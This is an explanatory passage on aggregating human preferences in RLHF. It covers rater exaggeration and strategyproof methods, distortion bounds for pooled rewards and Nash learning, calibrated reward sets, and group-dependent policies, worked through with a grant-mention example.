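Raters who know that a rule gives weight to strong preferences or to the worst-off can gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for both MaxMin-RLHF and the average rule of Zhong and colleagues. In its examples, the first rater values option $a$ at 0.5 and option $b$ at 0.75, but pretends that $a$ is worth 0.

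| Rule | Second rater's rewards for $a$ and $b$ | Scores of $a$ and $b$ if the first rater is honest | Scores if the first rater exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.5 and 0.375 | 0.5 and 0.375 | 0 and 0.375 |

Under both rules, the lie changes the choice from $a$ to $b$ and raises the first rater's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. The harm to others can be much larger. In another example, one rater pretends to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody. The sum rule then selects a response that is slightly better for that rater and nearly worthless to everyone else.

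Raters can exaggerate their preferences without stating any numbers, because the Bradley-Terry model treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. If well-off students chose omission 95% of the time instead of 73%, their fitted gap would rise from 1 to 3, and the average for mentioning the grant would fall from 1.2 to −0.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method removes this incentive completely, so that honesty is always a rater's best strategy, then in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total reward, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a deterministic rule of this kind must either follow one fixed voter or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose every rater has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the rest, and everyone's second choice is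 the same response, worth nearly 1 to all. Following one rater yields a total of about 1, while the shared second choice yields nearly $k$.

Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by also assuming that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. It estimates each rater's weights separately, draws a confidence region around them, and takes the median rater's weight for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over all the medians that the regions allow. If the weights were known exactly, raters would do best by reporting honestly. For example, when the median weight on a feature is negative, a rater who wants more of that feature is already above the median, so claiming a larger weight does not move it. With estimated weights, a rater can gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt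 n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. The data must cover every policy that a lie might bring about, not only the best one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method approaches the best average reward as raters and comparisons increase. This holds only if the median weight equals the average weight, as it does when preferences are spread symmetrically. In the grant example, the median student's reward for mentioning the grant is −1 and the average is 1.2, so the method would omit the grant however many students took part. The method resists exaggeration because it ignores how much people care, and for the same reason it omits a grant that matters a lot to the poor students.

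Wojtowicz and colleagues study an alternative that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's preference. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their answers count only when they are picked. Under this method, the assistant would mention the grant 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.24. They prove that the method can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, but the proof relies on cases like the grant, where a few people care intensely and the majority mildly disagree. The loss was limited on four datasets of real preferences because such cases were uncommon.

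Payments could give raters a reason to report honestly while still taking into account how strong their preferences are. Park and colleagues charge each rater the amount by which their report makes the result worse for others. Their proof assumes that a unit of money matters equally to everyone, which is doubtful when some raters are rich students and others are poor. None of these studies measured how often real raters misreport. Paid annotators who never use the system have little reason to misreport, but students do have a reason if they know their answers will decide what the assistant tells them about money.

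## What is lost by committing to one reward

A company that trains its assistant on one reward can lose in two ways. It may draw the wrong conclusion from comparisons about which answer has the highest average value, and even the best single answer may suit some students badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the first loss with a ratio from voting theory called distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any one policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces, for the population where the method does worst. A method with a distortion of 5 may achieve only a fifth of the best possible average utility.

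They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that a person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(a)-u(b)))$. The sharpness $\eta$ is the Bradley-Terry gap between a response worth 1 and one worth 0. (The paper calls it $\beta$, the letter used above for the KL coefficient.)

In the grant example the largest gap is 10, so $\eta$ can be 10. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1 to poor students and 0 to well-off ones, while omitting it is worth 0 to poor students and 0.1 to well-off ones. The average is 0.2 for mentioning the grant and 0.08 for omitting it, so a policy that follows the pooled reward and omits the grant falls short by a factor of 2.5. This factor depends on the zero points. If mentioning the grant were worth 0.9 to well-off students and omitting it were worth 1, every comparison would look the same, but the factor would be only 1.15. Distortion takes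 the worst case, so it covers both possibilities.

### The loss that no method can avoid

If 31.6% of students were poor instead of 20%, an answer that mentions the grant would win exactly half its comparisons with answers that omit it. Suppose the pool holds one answer that mentions the grant and 99 differently worded answers that omit it. Students split evenly on every pair, so with one comparison per student the data look like coin tosses, however many students take part. A method using these data can only guess which answer mentions the grant, even though that answer has 4.6 times the average utility of the others.

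If the well-off students cared even less, and the poor group shrank so that the splits stayed even, the ratio would approach 5. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. If people choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. If people never made mistakes, $\eta$ would be infinite and so would the bound, because choices would reveal nothing about strength of preference.

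When each person gives several comparisons, a method could do better by using how that person's answers relate to each other. Most standard voting rules ignore these relationships, so the bound still applies to those rules.

The pooled reward has a higher distortion than the unavoidable amount. Without a KL penalty, it selects the Borda winner, whose distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, or twice the unavoidable amount. This distortion never exceeds the square of the unavoidable amount, or 25 at $\eta=10$.

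### Staying close to a starting model

The pooled reward can do much worse when the policy has to stay near a starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses. With $\eta=10$, their example could look like this:

| Response | Reward to 99.9% of raters | Reward to 0.1% of raters | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $b$ | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| $c$ | 10 | 0 | 9.99 |

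Suppose $c$ makes up 99.9% of the comparison pool, and $a$ and $b$ share the rest equally. $b$ beats $c$ in 0.10% of their comparisons and $a$ beats $c$ in only 0.06%, because the few raters who like $b$ almost always choose it over $c$. The pooled fit therefore ranks $b$ above $a$, although $a$ is worth a hundred times as much on average.

This does harm only if the policy cannot freely give $c$, which the pooled fit ranks first. Suppose the starting model gives $a$ and $b$ equally often and almost never gives $c$. A limit of $\log 2$ on the KL divergence then lets the policy move freely between $a$ and $b$ but hardly lets it raise the probability of $c$. The policy moves to $b$ and achieves a hundredth of the possible average. In examples of this kind, the distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$.

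*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison pool and the starting model. It studies RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before policy training. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the pool and in the starting model. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the pool and the starting model have the same distribution, the distortion is of order $\eta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

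A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The numerical example above fits this even without clipping. The policy loses the full factor of 100 if the starting model gives $c$ with probability $10^{-300}$, but a factor of less than 3 if the probability is $10^{-22}$, because it then uses part of its KL limit to raise the probability of $c$ and still gives $a$ about a quarter of the time. A particular long text can easily have a probability of $10^{-300}$, but that would be an extreme mismatch for $c$, which stands for a kind of answer that fills nearly the whole comparison pool.

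So whether a pooled reward is nearly as good as possible depends on where the comparisons come from. A developer whose raters compare the starting model's responses has no mismatch, while one who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses may have a large one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the result for matched distributions also requires unlimited comparisons and independent draws of the two responses in each pair. Without independent draws, the ordinary pooled fit can have unlimited distortion even at a fixed $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with the same kind of fit and samples new and highly ranked models more often.

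Matching the distributions would not help the poor students. The factor of 2.5 in the grant example is well below 5, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee at $\eta=10$.

### Learning from win rates instead of a reward

A single reward must put responses in order, but majority preferences may not form a consistent order. Suppose students ask which college to apply to first, and the assistant can base its advice on cost, location or reputation. A majority of raters might prefer advice based on cost to advice based on location, another majority might prefer location to reputation, and a third might prefer reputation to cost.

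| Share of students | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cost | Location | Reputation |
| 40% | Location | Reputation | Cost |
| 35% | Reputation | Cost | Location |

If students always choose the advice they prefer, cost beats location with 60% of the votes, location beats reputation with 65%, and reputation beats cost with 75%. No reward can agree with all three majorities, since it would have to rank cost above location, location above reputation, and reputation above cost. If all three kinds of advice are equally common in the pool, the pooled fit ranks reputation first. It predicts that location beats reputation 48% of the time, but the true figure is 65%.

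Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, works with the win rates directly. A preference model takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. Training then treats alignment as a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce the response that people prefer. Writing $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ wins, the method looks for

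$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is another worst case, but over rival policies instead of candidate rewards. Both players have the same options, so the best policy wins at least half the time against any rival. With a short list of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that selects probabilities instead of a winner. In the college example it recommends cost 30% of the time, location 50% and reputation 20%. Against a policy that always recommends reputation, it wins

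$$0.3\times0.25+0.5\times0.65+0.2\times0.5=0.5,$$

and it also wins half the time against the other two. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always gives that response.

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so developers approximate the solution through self-play. Halpern and colleagues describe this as training the policy against opponents generated from its own successive versions. At each step, a response's reward is its win rate against the current opponent, so the reward changes as the opponent changes. A KL penalty on both players keeps them near the starting model.

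Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. Let $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. Between 0 and $\eta$ the logistic curve lies below its tangent at 0 and above the straight line joining its endpoints, and it is symmetric around 0. It follows that, for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\big(\tfrac14u-\ell v\big).$$

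Let $U_N$ be the average utility of the Nash policy and $U^*$ that of the best policy within the same KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best one, so averaging the inequality over people and responses gives $0\le\eta(\tfrac14U_N-\ell U^*)$. Therefore $U^*/U_N\le1/(4\ell)$, which equals the unavoidable distortion. With unlimited comparisons, the argument does not depend on how common each response was in the pool, so a mismatch between the pool and the starting model does not weaken the bound.

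The guarantee is about the worst case. Nash learning still omits the grant, because responses that omit it win 58.5% of comparisons. Nash learning can also, by chance, give two students different advice on the same question. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of a response can affect a maximal lottery, however similar they are, although exact copies do not.

A majority cycle also doesn't rule out using a single reward to pursue the highest average. The students' average rewards still rank the three kinds of advice. A majority may disagree with part of that ranking, but maximizing the average doesn't require majority agreement.

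### A set of rewards that disagree as people do

Another approach keeps several rewards and matches their disagreement to the raters'. In a calibrated set, for every pair of responses, the share of rewards that rank one above the other equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the college question, three rewards with weights of 25%, 40% and 35%, one for each row of the table, would reproduce the whole cycle. Halpern, Micha and two co-authors proposed such sets in 2025, with a method that needs neither the raters' identities nor a list of groups. The spread of a calibrated set does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, unlike that of an ordinary ensemble.

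The rewards in such a set need not match the preferences of any real group, because very different tastes can produce the same even splits. In the summary example above, any two rewards that rank the short, medium and long summaries in opposite orders would fit the splits. Medium could be ranked first under neither reward, or first under one and last under the other. Response noise also counts as disagreement, so in the grant example, rewards that favour omission would get only 58.5% of the weight, although 80% of students prefer omission.

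Someone must still decide how to turn the set of rewards into answers. Halpern and colleagues mention showing the user several answers, distilling them into a consensus statement, matching the user's stated preference, or picking a reward at random each time. Several answers take longer to read, and a consensus statement may leave out what a minority needs. Picking at random keeps answers varied, which is useful in creative writing, but a poor student would hear about the grant only by chance.

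### A policy that depends on the user's group

If the assistant knows something about the user, it can give different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method for groups that may overlap, since one student can be poor, a parent and over thirty. A separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ policies, each with little data.

One algorithm keeps a separate set of response probabilities for each group. For each user, it takes a weighted average of the probabilities for the user's groups. The user then compares two responses, and the algorithm updates the probabilities and weights of only those groups. The final policy is the average of the policies from all training rounds.

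With enough comparisons, no fixed mix of responses beats this policy by much within any group. The distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population then holds for each group, by the same argument. A group's error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of its members who take part, and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

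Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the result on other people's ratings. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played different personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the measured ratio for the group that did worst, not a worst case over all possible populations.

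| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, a random coffee was better than either policy trained for the whole population. Those policies raised average welfare but lowered it in several groups. The group-based policy was only slightly better than random coffee. Its advantage over an untrained policy was much larger for the sky answers, partly because two of the six answers were false and the untrained policy gave one of those two a third of the time.

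The simulated raters made no mistakes, so $\eta$ was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With $\eta=4$, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 for the group-based policy and 1.27 for Nash learning. With $\eta$ at 1 or below, a version that compared randomly chosen pairs did slightly worse than a random choice of coffee. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the ratings, so other groups might benefit less.

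For the grant question with only two possible answers, the methods compare as follows if training follows each one's choice completely.

| Method | Who hears about the grant | Average reward, relative to omission | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward or Nash learning | Nobody | 0 | Anonymous comparisons |
| Random choice from a calibrated set | Everyone, 41.5% of the time | 0.50 | Anonymous comparisons |
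| Average of the groups' rewards | Everyone | 1.2 | Each group's size and strength of preference |
| Policy that depends on the group | Poor students | 2 | Each user's group |

The group-based policy does best without comparing one group's rewards with the other's. It depends only on which answer each group prefers, and anonymous comparisons within each group show this clearly. When members of the same group disagree, choosing an answer for them again requires a common scale for their rewards.

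### When people must share an answer

Some decisions should not depend on what the user's group wants. If someone asks for help poisoning a neighbour, a policy fitted to the user's preferences would give that help, and the neighbour would suffer the harm. A developer can exclude such responses for everyone and let tone, length and emphasis vary in the remaining responses. People will still disagree about where the limit belongs, so the developer needs one rule to settle it, and any common limit will block some harmless requests. Facts shouldn't vary by group either, even if some users prefer a false explanation. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

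The assistant must also give users the same answer when it cannot tell them apart. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the information about a user is unrelated to what the user wants, no method can improve on the worst-case bound for a single policy. Partial information helps, but the assistant still has to guess. With the rewards in the grant example, it should mention the grant whenever the chance that a student is poor exceeds 1 in 11, because a poor student gains ten times as much as a well-off student loses. This uncertainty is about a fact, so asking the student could resolve it.

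Suppose the company instead guesses each student's income from their messages, and is right 90% of the time in both groups. If it mentions the grant only to students it takes to be poor, the average reward is

$$0.2\times0.9\times10-0.8\times0.1\times1=1.72.$$

Giving everyone the one-line mention from the earlier example also averages 1.72. It requires no guess about anyone's income and informs every poor student, whereas guessing leaves one in ten of them uninformed.
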